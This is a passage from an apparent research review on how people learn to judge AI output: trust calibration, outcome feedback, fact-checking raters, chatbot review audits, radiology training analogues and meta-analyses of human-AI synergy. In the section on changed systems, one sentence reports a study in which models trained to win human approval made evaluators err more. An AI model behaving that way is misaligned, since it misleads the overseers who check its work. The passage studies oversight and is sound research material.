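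### New tasks

Experiments on new tasks have mostly measured what people expect of an AI and how far they rely on it. An early paper, *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), studied how people generalise from a single answer. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

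For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the AI's answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other, so the researchers had to steer the survey towards pairs where it was likely to. They also trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds. On average, it predicted a 46% chance after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. An error on a chemistry question would probably affect expectations about metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom would not affect expectations about arithmetic. Success on an easy question did little to change expectations about a hard one, but failure on the easy question often lowered them.

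When a human expert answers one question correctly, it is sensible to expect correct answers to similar questions, but this inference can fail for an AI whose abilities are uneven. Meta's Llama 2 correctly tracked which positions players held after a series of swaps in one football puzzle, then failed a nearly identical puzzle. People who had seen the first answer had become more confident about the second.

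Vafa and colleagues used their predictions of people's beliefs to score eight language models. GPT-4 matched expectations best if people would use a model whenever they thought it more than 50% likely to be right, but worst if they required 99%, as they might when wrong answers matter far more than right ones. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

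The evidence for that conclusion is thin, though. At the 99% level, the score is roughly the average doubt people would feel about questions the model gets wrong. GPT-4 scored 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca had the best score, 0.392. People would therefore have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca about 61%. The models are also long out of date, and each judgement followed a single answer, so the survey can't show what people would learn from a series of graded answers.

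*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports the main results of a preregistered experiment on this question with 240 participants. The researchers presented the AI as a single assistant but fixed its accuracy at 30% for grammar items, 60% for travel plans and 90% for questions about pictures. Participants did the three tasks in random order, with 7,200 trials in total, and could either answer each item themselves or let the AI answer. Many participants hardly changed their ratings of the AI's accuracy.

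Participants carried some of their belief about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. For every ten points higher a person's belief was at the end of one task, their starting belief in the next was about three points higher, or about four in a simpler analysis. Some of this could reflect personality, since an optimist will give high ratings on every task. But when the analysis left out people's own earlier ratings, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted their next starting belief. Because the order of the tasks was random, this suggests that experience affected people's beliefs.

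Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a departure from rationality because the tasks were unrelated. That standard is arguably too strict, since people were using the same assistant throughout and its success at one task can be reasonable evidence of general competence. Whether three points in ten is too much depends on how closely a real system's abilities are correlated, which the participants could not have known.

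The experiment also had a benchmark for learning within a task. Before each task, participants said what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer. Suppose someone starts at 60% and predicts 68% after a right answer and 48% after a wrong one. Those figures fit a person who reasons as if they had already seen four answers, 2.4 of them right, because 3.4/5 is 68% and 2.4/5 is 48%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then determines how far they should move after each answer:

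Bayesian change = (*f* − *m*) / (*n*₀ + *t*)

Here *f* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, *m* is the Bayesian estimate just before the answer, *n*₀ is the number of imagined earlier answers, and *t* counts the real ones. If the AI's first answer is right, this person should raise their estimate by (1 − 0.60)/5, or 8 percentage points. On average, participants moved their estimates in the right direction but only 0.52 times as far as they should have, which would be about 4 points here.

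That figure comes from 3,430 updates for which the participants' predictions passed strict checks. With looser checks, which kept up to 6,560 updates, the figure was 0.47 to 0.49. Careless answers to the hypothetical questions would also push the figure below 1, so part of this apparent caution may be measurement error.

Slow learning makes a mistaken starting belief last longer. After ten graded answers, the Bayesian in the example would have closed 10/14, or 71%, of the gap between the starting belief and the AI's observed accuracy. Someone who moved half as far would have closed 36%.

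Carry-over probably had only a modest effect on reliance. After adjusting for people's confidence in themselves, a ten-point higher belief in the AI multiplied the odds of letting it answer by about 1.21, so a three-point carry-over would multiply them by only about 1.06. General attitude mattered more to starting beliefs than carry-over did. Each extra point on a five-point scale of readiness to trust automation went with a starting belief about eight points higher.

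Nobody in this experiment had to mark an AI answer as right or wrong, so it can show that trust carries over from one task to another, but not whether learning to find bad grammar corrections makes someone better at finding flaws in a travel plan.

### Changed systems

When a system's reliability changes, feedback gives people a chance to notice, but the trust they report may not change with it. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, asked 80 people whether images contained more orange or more blue pixels. The split was 51 to 49, so the difference was very hard to see. An automated aid recommended an answer, and participants learned the correct answer after every trial. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

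Average trust showed no reliable change from block to block in either group, although the researchers had expected it to follow reliability. People who started with a perfect aid trusted their aid more throughout than the other group did, even though by the end theirs was no better than chance and the other group's was perfect.

A lack of evidence can't explain this, because participants saw 50 graded items at each level of accuracy. A person might well miss a single ten-point change in accuracy, but a handful of graded items is enough to tell a nearly perfect aid from one that is right half the time.

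Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability, more steeply in the group whose aid was getting worse. This could have happened without any adjustment on their part, because someone who agreed with the aid on every trial would score 100% in its best block and 50% in its worst. Holland and Neyedli take the pattern as a sign of complacency, especially among people whose aid was reliable at first.

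The result has other possible explanations. Participants rated their trust on a single slider, which they may have stopped using carefully, and those who could barely see the colour difference had little to gain from rejecting even a poor aid. Every participant received feedback, so the experiment can't show whether trust would have been even less accurate without it. People did better in the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, where accuracy largely recovered after a run of confidently wrong answers. In that experiment, the AI showed a confidence score that became informative again once the run ended.

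Distrust can also spread from one system to another. Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. If a hospital replaces a bad product, staff may therefore distrust the new one before they have seen it work.

All three experiments leave open whether people who have learned to find one model's mistakes can also find its successor's. The successor's mistakes may also be harder to see. A 2024 study found that human evaluators made more errors after developers had trained the models to win human approval.

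### An experiment on AI output

An experiment to settle whether the skill carries over would need to train people on some kinds of error and test them on others, changing only one thing at a time between training and test. AI-written summaries would suit this experiment because participants could check each one against its source. The errors might be wrong numbers, false attributions, missing caveats, invented references, and confusions of cause and effect. Researchers could take them from existing datasets in which experts have marked real mistakes.

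Each participant would judge 150 summaries, a third of them wrong, in one of five randomly assigned groups:

| Group | Error types in training | Outcome feedback | Checking procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | Yes | No |
| 2 | Four | Yes | No |
| 3 | Four | No | No |
| 4 | Four | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Four | No | Yes |

Comparing groups 2 and 3 would isolate the effect of feedback, and comparing groups 1 and 2 would show whether varied errors help. Comparing groups 4 and 5 would show whether feedback still helps when people have a procedure to follow. The fifth error type would appear only in the test, and which type this was would vary between participants so that an unusually easy type couldn't distort the result.

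Participants would take a test a week later, without feedback, on four sets of 80 items, half of them wrong. The first set would contain new summaries with familiar errors, and the second would contain the error type held back from training. The third would contain familiar errors in another kind of document, such as letters to patients. The fourth would contain summaries with familiar errors from a different AI model. Participants would name the mistake in every item they rejected, and the researchers would report *d′* and the threshold separately for each set.

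If individual *d′* scores had a standard deviation of 0.4, slightly more than in the baggage experiment with safe objects, the study would need about 63 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between two groups. That is 315 people in all, and correcting for multiple comparisons would raise the number. At a minute per item, each person would need nearly eight hours, spread over several days.

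If group 2 does better than group 3 on the held-back error type and correctly names the mistakes, that would be good evidence that feedback teaches a skill that transfers. A higher catch rate with no gain in *d′* would suggest only that people had become more suspicious. To test whether people rely on a surface cue, the researchers could leave citations out of most of the wrong summaries in training, then restore them in half of the test items. People who had learned to check the content would do about equally well on both halves.

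## Reviewers observed over weeks and months

Most laboratory sessions with AI last less than an hour, and the fifty trials of the dots experiment took about nine minutes. People who review AI output for a living do it for months, long enough to improve, forget what they learned, lose interest or leave. Records of their work can show how long improvement continues, but they are harder to interpret than experiments because much besides the reviewers' skill changes in that time.

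### Fact-checkers who improved with practice

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested people recruited online from the same pool of raters in several waves. The raters judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. They could search the web, and the ground truth was the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers.

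Without AI help, 475 raters were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave, and raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time in a later wave. The increase closed about 60% of the gap between the raters and the researchers' AI fact-checker, which scored 87.7%.

Outcome feedback probably doesn't explain this gain. Raters took a short comprehension quiz with immediate feedback before they started, but the paper describes no feedback on the sentences they rated. By the later wave, many raters had practised on this task or on other teams' fact-checking tasks, so the gain is mainly evidence about practice.

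The rise in average accuracy may also reflect which raters came back. Jain and colleagues report an average for each wave and don't follow individuals from one wave to the next. If half of the first raters were 85% accurate and half were 65% accurate, the average would be 75%. If nine in ten of the later raters came from the more accurate half, the average would rise to 83% without anyone learning.

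The sentences stayed the same, so they can't have become easier. Few raters can have remembered them, because someone who judged 42 sentences in the first wave and a random 28 in the later one would, on average, see fewer than one sentence twice. Greater effort is also unlikely to explain the whole rise. In a separate test on difficult sentences, the researchers offered to double raters' hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. Accuracy was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

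Raters could answer "Can't confidently assess", which counted as a mistake, so those who stopped choosing it would have scored higher even if they were guessing. The paper also reports accuracy but not separate catch and false-alarm rates, so it doesn't show whether raters became better at finding errors or just less likely to reject correct sentences.

The raters' majority verdicts may have improved much less than their individual ones. In the later wave, the majority was right 85.8% of the time. For the first wave, the paper gives 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix. If the higher figure is right, practice mainly removed mistakes that other raters would have outvoted. However, the later majorities came from fewer ratings per sentence (3.6 on average, compared with 5.5), which would have lowered their accuracy.

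### Sending people the hard cases

The AI fact-checker splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations as evidence, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

When confidence was 62% or lower, the researchers replaced the AI's verdict with the majority verdict of the first-wave raters. This sent 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, to people. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences and people on 71.3%, or about 200. The AI was right on about 1,513 of the remaining 1,638, so the combined accuracy was

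(1,513 + 200) / 1,918 = 89.3%

That is higher than the AI's 87.7%, even though people were less accurate than the AI overall. The benefit might be smaller on new sentences, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off and measured the result on the same sentences.

They then gave separate groups of about 72 raters each different kinds of help from the AI. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences.

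| Help shown | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% can be worked out from the other figures in its row. Search results with quoted evidence were the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts tended to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

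In another round, raters saw only the search results and evidence, and their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences. Combining these verdicts with the AI's raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%, the best result in the study. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the improvement over 89.3%. They opened this round to everyone who had taken part before, then compared it with the unassisted raters from the first wave.

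By the final wave, combined accuracy was almost the same with unassisted raters (90.3%) as with raters who saw the evidence (90.5%). On the difficult sentences, unassisted raters were now right 74.1% of the time, and evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than those with no help.

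One reason may be that poor advice lowers people's accuracy more as they improve. The AI was right on 60.5% of the difficult sentences. If raters adopted its verdict on a random fifth of them, a rater who would otherwise be 67.3% accurate would lose 1.4 percentage points, and one who would otherwise be 74.1% accurate would lose 2.7. An employer who tests an AI aid on new reviewers should therefore test it again once they have experience.

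### Chatbot reviewers under daily audit

A longer record comes from Meta, where reviewers checked customers' conversations with chatbots that answer on behalf of businesses. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, Luo and Gao (2026) describe how reviewers judged whether a conversation had failed and whether the chatbot or missing business information was responsible. An AI judge rated the same conversations independently. More skilled reviewers settled disagreements, and auditors checked the results.

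The main measure was the net detection rate, which is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and a reviewer who can't tell good conversations from bad ones scores 0. In the earlier scoring example, Reviewer A would score 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 and Reviewer B would score 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15.

Over 138 daily readings, or about four and a half months, the human reviewers' net detection rate rose by 0.11 to 0.16 on the four questions the audit tracked. It then stayed flat for ten weeks, with no reading moving by more than 0.05. After that, the reviewers' labels matched the auditors' on every question. Luo and Gao treat this as a breakdown in the measurement, not perfect performance, and say nobody should report a score for the reviewers beyond that point.

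Each of the 138 readings covers the previous 14 days, so neighbouring readings share most of their data, and the whole series amounts to only about eleven separate fortnights. It also covers just one chatbot in one locale.

The net detection rate can rise without any gain in sensitivity. In the earlier example where Reviewer B became more suspicious but no more sensitive, the rate would double from 0.15 to about 0.31, as large a rise as any the reviewers achieved. Luo and Gao say label quality can improve when reviewers who had labelled almost everything negative start to find more positives, which could also be due to greater suspicion without greater sensitivity.

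Luo and Gao call their study observational because they had no comparison group and because, during the same months, the company revised its guidelines, released new versions of the AI judge, trained reviewers and changed which conversations it audited. The AI judge's net detection rate also rose, by 0.17 to 0.55. Since people and the AI judge worked from the same specification and reference labels, clearer rules could have improved both.

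Meta also tested reviewers every two weeks on conversations with known answers and reallocated reviewers more than 70 times as a result. Reallocation can raise the average net detection rate even if no reviewer improves. For example, if reviewers with a rate of 0.40 do 40% of the work and reviewers with a rate of 0.70 do the rest, the average is 0.58. Moving all the weaker reviewers to other work raises the average to 0.70.

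The reviewers' everyday feedback was probably selective, too. When a reviewer and the AI judge agreed, their label became final, so a mistake they had both made could be discovered only through an audit or a test. Mistakes that only the reviewer made were much easier to discover.

### Other reasons a curve can rise

Reviewers can appear to improve because the items are easier. In *The learning curve in bladder MRI using VI-RADS assessment score*, three trainee radiologists' agreement with an expert rose from 65% to 82% over the first 100 scans, then levelled off. One trainee did especially well on the second batch of 50 scans and worse on the third. The second batch contained only five scans that the trainee had rated as low quality, which may explain the peak.

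The order of the items can also hide a plateau. The trainees in the study by Stegarescu and colleagues, who read 200 prostate scans with feedback, also rated the quality of each image. Their agreement with the experts on image quality rose early, stayed roughly flat from scan 50 to scan 150, then rose by about 19 percentage points over the last 50 scans. A study that stopped at 150 scans would have appeared to show a plateau. Because everyone read the scans in the same order, the late rise could have come from further learning or from easier images.

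New guidelines can raise scores by settling what counts as an error. Suppose reviewers and auditors disagree about whether a chatbot may ask for an order number before an email address. A rule on the order immediately removes those disagreements, even if reviewers notice the same things as before. If experts revise the answer key at the same time, scores from before and after are no longer comparable.

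A change in the AI can raise or lower reviewers' scores. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of blatant errors and 40% of subtle ones. If half of the errors are blatant, the catch rate is 65%. An update that makes 70% of errors blatant raises it to 75%. An update that removes all the blatant errors lowers it to 40%, so the reviewers look worse because the system has improved. Scores on live output can therefore mislead managers unless reviewers also judge a fixed set of older outputs from time to time.

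The audit itself may change, as it did in *Long distance longitudinal prostate MRI quality assurance from startup to 12 months*. A radiologist at an experienced hospital checked the work of four colleagues at a new scanning programme 240 miles away and discussed the results with them by phone. For the first six months the radiologist checked every scan, and after that only the "difficult" ones and those the colleagues had judged unlikely to show cancer. Comparing the two halves of the year would mix up the colleagues' progress with the change in cases.

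People also have to get used to a test. *The diagnostic expertise acceleration module (DEAM)* describes a 50-case exercise in medical diagnosis in which everyone's learning curve, including that of senior doctors, levelled off within about 14 cases. The researchers think participants were mostly adjusting to the format. Of the 50 interns invited, 19 started and 5 finished, so the end of the interns' curve describes only the most persistent.

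Comparing newcomers with experienced reviewers would help separate these explanations. If similar newcomers judge the same outputs under the same guidelines and do just as well, the rise probably came from the guidelines, the items or the AI. If the experienced reviewers do better, an employer would still need to check that they weren't better from the start, for example by looking at their first scores.

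### Longer curves in medical training

Medical courses avoid some of these problems because teachers can set the cases and the correct answers in advance and give feedback after every case. Like baggage screening, these courses are only an analogue of AI oversight, but some last long enough to show what happens after the first quick gains.

Starvaggi, Bouchard and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Musculoskeletal Radiograph Interpretation Among Orthopaedic Surgery Postgraduate Trainees*, collected 64,489 readings of children's X-rays from 115 trainee surgeons. The trainees decided whether each X-ray showed a fracture or dislocation, marked where it was and rated how serious it was, then immediately saw the right answer. They had 12 weeks to reach 90% on three measures: overall accuracy, the share of injuries found and the share of normal X-rays correctly identified as normal.

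Between the first and last 25 cases, accuracy rose from 84.4% to 94.9%. The catch rate rose from 78.2% to 91.6%, while the false-alarm rate fell from 11.3% to 4.8%. The *d′* computed from these averages rose from about 2.0 to 3.0, so a change of threshold can't explain the improvement. Trainees also became faster, going from 66 seconds per case to 19.

Trainees who reached the standard needed a median of 141 cases, but the fastest needed 58 and the slowest 909. The median also differed by body part. It was 95 cases for the pelvis and thigh and 433 for the ankle and foot. Trainees never reached the standard in 54 of their 246 attempts, so the typical number for everyone who starts is probably higher than 141. An employer who gave every reviewer the same number of practice items would train some too little and waste the time of others.

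Trainees grew more confident as they improved, calling 68% of their judgements "definite" at the start and 90% at the end. Over the whole course, 7.8% of the definite judgements were wrong, compared with 23.7% of the "probable" ones. Their confidence helped show which readings needed a second look, though most of their wrong definite judgements were missed injuries.

The study had no control group, and Starvaggi and colleagues warn that volunteers may have been unusually motivated and that getting used to the platform may have helped. The stopping rule may also have exaggerated the gain. Trainees could stop practicing a body region as soon as they reached the standard, so their final cases may include a lucky run. Someone whose true accuracy is 88% has about a 41% chance of getting at least 23 of any 25 cases right.

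An earlier study shows how much people can improve without feedback. In *The learning curve in prostate MRI interpretation*, Rosenkrantz, Ayoola and colleagues (2017) asked six trainee radiologists to look for tumours in 124 scans. Three saw the correct answer after each scan and three didn't. The scans came in four batches of 31, each with the same mix of positive and negative cases.

Both groups were 58.1% accurate on the first batch. On later batches, the group given feedback was 72% to 77% accurate, and the group without it was 71% to 75% accurate. Improvement slowed after about 40 scans in both groups. Rosenkrantz and colleagues conclude that most of the learning was self-directed.

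However, the two groups seem to have improved in different ways. Trainees without feedback cut their false alarm rate from 46% to between 19% and 32%, but found no more tumours. Trainees with feedback also raised fewer false alarms, and the share of tumours they found rose from about 60% in the first two batches to between 72% and 77% in the last two. With three people in each group, that rise could be due to chance (*p* = 0.052). If the rise is real, practice alone might teach people reviewing AI outputs to stop objecting to correct ones without teaching them to find more errors.

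These studies don't show how long the skill lasts. Boutis, Pecaric and colleagues (2019) tested this directly in *The effect of testing and feedback on the forgetting curves*. They had 106 medical trainees practise on 80 elbow X-rays, then randomly assigned them to different testing schedules for the following year. Trainees who took no tests during the year lost 8.1% relative to the others. Those who judged 20 X-rays every two months kept their skill, and including feedback in some of those tests made no detectable difference. With only about 20 people in each tested group, the study could have missed a small benefit of feedback. Still, a short test every two months would be an easy precaution for reviewers who rarely see an error.

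### Experienced reviewers at work

Professionals may improve less than trainees on a course. Salka, Shankar and Troost (2022) followed fellowship-trained radiologists through their first 200 prostate scans in ordinary practice. The share of suspicious findings that turned out to be cancer didn't change significantly with experience at any of three levels of suspicion. The radiologists' results became more consistent after the first 50 scans, and the researchers suggest 50 as a possible minimum for training, as part of a quality programme with feedback.

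The radiologists may have had little left to learn, but the measure could also have missed some of their progress. It covers only the findings they flagged, so it would not show whether they were overlooking fewer tumours. They probably also got less feedback on missed cancers than on false alarms because, as Stegarescu and colleagues point out, many patients whose scans look normal or nearly normal never have a biopsy.

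Programmers who review colleagues' code seem to keep improving for about a year, far longer than any of the courses lasted. In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) analysed 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects and found that the share of useful comments rose steeply during a reviewer's first year, then levelled off. Reviewers may take this long because they have to learn how a large project works as well as what mistakes look like.

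The Microsoft figures measure how useful reviewers' comments were, not the share of bugs reviewers caught. The researchers trained a program to recognise useful comments and applied it to the whole collection, so a bug that a reviewer missed left no comment to count. A reviewer who raised only the most obvious problems could score well while missing most of the serious ones. The code also came from colleagues, whose habits a reviewer can learn over a year, whereas a company can replace an AI model overnight.

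## What pooled studies of human-AI teams show about feedback

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, so it can cover far more tasks than any single experiment and compare studies that gave people outcome feedback with studies that didn't. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known meta-analysis of human-AI teams and covers 370 results from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

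### Measuring synergy

Human-AI synergy means that the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Human augmentation means only that the team does better than the person alone. To combine accuracy, error and quality scores, Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, which divides it by the standard deviation of the scores and corrects slightly for small samples:

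*g* = [(team average − comparison average) / standard deviation] × [1 − 3 / (4 · df − 1)]

For two groups, df is the total number of people minus two. Suppose 30 people checking contracts alone average 70% accuracy, 30 others with AI help average 76%, and the AI alone is 80% accurate. If the standard deviation is ten percentage points, the correction is 0.987. Augmentation is then 0.6 × 0.987 = 0.59, and synergy is −0.4 × 0.987 = −0.39. The AI made people more accurate, but the company would have had more accurate checks if it had used the AI alone.

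Across the 370 results, augmentation averaged 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) and synergy averaged −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). In the contract example, a synergy of −0.23 would be a loss of about two percentage points.

When people choose between fixed answers, a team can reach zero synergy without anyone spotting an error. Someone who always accepts a better AI's answers does as well as the AI, and someone who always ignores a worse AI does as well as they would alone. Learning how far to trust a system in general can therefore raise synergy to zero but no higher. To get above zero, people have to follow the AI on some items and overrule it on others, and mostly be right about when to do each.

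Synergy depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. It averaged 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) when people did and −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) when the AI did. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one paper, which used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on both. People classifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, better than either alone. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone.

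Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Gaps in skill also matter because people who choose at random whenever they disagree with the AI end up with an accuracy midway between the two partners' accuracies. For the hotel reviews, that would be 64%, nine points below the AI, so people would need considerable skill at choosing just to match it. If both partners were equally accurate, choosing at random would not lower accuracy, and any skill at choosing would produce synergy.

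Newer AI systems haven't changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI. By late October 2026, synergy averaged −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) across the 171 results that allowed the comparison. Neither meta-analysis reports whether feedback made a difference.

### The ten studies with feedback

Berger and colleagues coded each condition in the 74 studies from the 2024 meta-analysis for opportunities to learn. Only ten studies gave outcome feedback, and they supplied 98 of the 370 results. None of the 74 studies randomly varied whether people received feedback. The typical study was a single session of 30 trials without practice.

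Only three of the ten studies tracked how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial. The rest reported averages, which can hide learning. If a team's synergy rose steadily from −0.3 to 0.3 during a session, the reported average would be zero. Berger and colleagues therefore think their results may understate what feedback can achieve.

Their main estimates of synergy were:

| Conditions | Results pooled | Synergy (*g*) | 95% credible interval | Bayes factor |
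|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 | 1.4 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 | 0.92 |
| With AI explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 17.14 |
| With AI explanations, with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 4.02 |

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if synergy differs from zero than if it is exactly zero. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely would end up 94% sure of a difference with a factor of 17, 80% sure with a factor of 4, and still undecided with a factor of 0.92. The loss among people who had explanations but no feedback is therefore the only well-supported estimate in the table. The evidence that people with both explanations and feedback did better than the stronger partner is moderate at best, and the interval extends well below zero.

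Across all studies, the estimated difference in synergy between conditions with and without feedback was 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69), with a Bayes factor of 2.36. This is weak evidence, enough to move someone from 50% to about 70% sure that feedback was associated with synergy. Among studies with explanations, the difference was 0.60 (0 to 0.94) and the Bayes factor was 21, which is strong evidence of an association.

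When people saw no explanations, the factor was 0.59, which slightly favours no difference. Of the 98 results with feedback, 74 came from these conditions, so the case for feedback depends mainly on the other 24.

Even the strong result doesn't show that feedback taught people to find the AI's errors. Synergy could have risen from −0.31 to zero just because people better judged how much to trust the AI in general, and the data don't show that it rose above zero.

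### Why explanations might need feedback

Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the right answers. Suppose an AI labels a hotel review as fake and highlights the words that influenced it most. A reader who isn't told the right answer can judge only whether the highlighted words sound suspicious, so a wrong label may look as well supported as a right one. With feedback, the reader might discover that the AI is usually wrong when it highlights the name of a city, and start overruling it in those cases.

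Berger and colleagues found some support for this in three studies with data on individual trials. People learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals. This also fits the idea of a kind learning environment, in which feedback is accurate and useful cues are visible.

By contrast, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), one of the studies that gave people both feedback and explanations, found that explanations didn't increase the benefit of working with an AI. People answered three sets of questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Teams did better than either partner alone, but explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Even with feedback, people evidently didn't learn to use the explanations to catch errors.

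Ahn and colleagues tested feedback and explanations together in their speed-dating experiments, randomly assigning both. They predicted that feedback would help most when people had no explanation, the opposite of what Berger and colleagues later proposed. Neither prediction held, because adding explanations did not detectably change the effect of feedback on reliance or accuracy in either experiment.

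This is evidence against a large, immediate benefit from combining them. But the analysis covered only ten couples per person, and it is hard to predict whether two people want a second date. People may need many more examples to learn which explanations accompany errors.

### Differences between the studies

Studies that gave feedback may also have differed from the others in ways that made synergy easier. The tasks in the feedback studies included predicting reoffending, screening baggage, forecasting basketball games and sorting recyclables, according to the appendix by Berger and colleagues. Only four of these ten studies included explanations, so the 24 results with both feedback and explanations come from four studies at most. With so few studies, the design of one can strongly affect the average.

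Bansal and colleagues, for example, deliberately chose an AI about as accurate as their participants, which makes synergy easier to achieve with or without feedback. Their teams' success may be due more to that choice than to feedback.

Even if feedback had no effect, the balance of skill between people and AI could produce the averages Berger and colleagues found, −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it. If synergy were always 0.46 where people are better than the AI and −0.54 where they are worse, people would have to be better in 37% of the results without feedback and 66% of those with it. For the studies with explanations, the shares would have to be 23% without feedback and 84% with it. An imbalance that large is less likely, though it could happen with only four studies on one side.

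Berger and colleagues added the factors from the original meta-analysis to their model one at a time, and feedback was still associated with higher synergy in all 12 versions. That makes it less likely that any one of these factors explains the whole association, but several could do so together. The original analysis also recorded only which partner was better, so it treated an AI that was one point ahead of people the same as one that was twenty points ahead.

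Session length can also distort the comparison, because *g* depends on how much people's scores vary. Suppose people's true accuracy averages 75%, with a standard deviation of five points. Luck would raise the standard deviation of their scores to about 9.4 points on a 30-item test, but only to 5.9 on a 200-item test, so a four-point advantage would give a *g* of about 0.43 on the short test and 0.68 on the long one. If studies with feedback had longer sessions than those without, any synergy in them would look larger.

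Berger and colleagues say themselves that their results are correlational and that only experiments that vary people's opportunities to learn can support firmer conclusions.

### Experiments that leave out necessary information

Researchers who study human-AI decisions have paid much more attention to explanations than to feedback. One survey found outcome feedback in only 6 of 124 studies. An early version of that survey, *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* by Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), lists about 30 papers that tested explanations showing which features influenced a prediction.

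Many experiments also leave out information that people need to make good decisions. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 46 studies from the survey. Researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions in 39 of them, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, for a perfectly rational person to work out the best response.

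Hullman and colleagues give the example of an experiment on booking flights. Participants learn that an AI predicts delays with 80% accuracy, and they lose 50 cents each time they book a delayed flight or turn down one that is on time. They aren't told how often flights are delayed or, after each decision, whether that flight was delayed.

Suppose the AI is equally accurate for delayed and punctual flights, and it predicts a delay. If half of all flights are delayed, the chance that this one will be late is 80%, so the participant should turn it down. If only 10% are delayed, the chance is

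(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 31%

The participant should then book the flight despite the warning. Someone who doesn't know the delay rate can't tell which choice is better, so it would be unfair to say they trust the AI too much or too little.

Feedback could gradually teach participants the delay rate they weren't told. If 10% of flights were delayed, a participant who made 20 decisions would see about five warnings, and one or two would be right. Hullman and colleagues note that people learn little from any one trial, so experiments that rely on feedback alone tend to need many trials. The researchers could also tell participants the delay rate directly. Some of the benefit of feedback in experiments may therefore come from making up for poor instructions, and reviewers who already know a system's error rate would gain less from feedback.

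Berger and colleagues suggest on this basis that the average loss reflects how researchers study teams, and that better designs would show more synergy. That may be right, but many workplaces also fail to tell reviewers how often a system errs or whether their judgements were correct. The average loss may describe those workplaces quite well.

### Comparison with the randomised evidence

The randomised comparisons of feedback are separate evidence from the 2024 meta-analysis, because their final versions appeared before 2020 or after June 2023, outside the period it covers. Like the pooled studies, they show that feedback can bring a team closer to the performance of a better AI. In the factory inspection experiment, for example, feedback moved students with the good alarm from clearly negative synergy to nearly zero.

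The randomised evidence gives less support to the idea that feedback makes explanations useful. A better test would repeat Ahn and colleagues' design with an AI about as accurate as the participants, errors that the explanations could help reveal, and a few hundred graded items per person.

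## What people rely on when nobody tells them the answer

Many reviewers never find out whether the outputs they approved were right. They judge the AI by how often it agrees with them, how sure it sounds, how its answers hold up under questioning and what they can find online. These signals don't always help. In the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues, students without feedback relied on an always-wrong chatbot as much as on an always-right one. But those students had only four conversations, and people with longer experience of an adviser sometimes do better.

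### Agreement with one's own judgement

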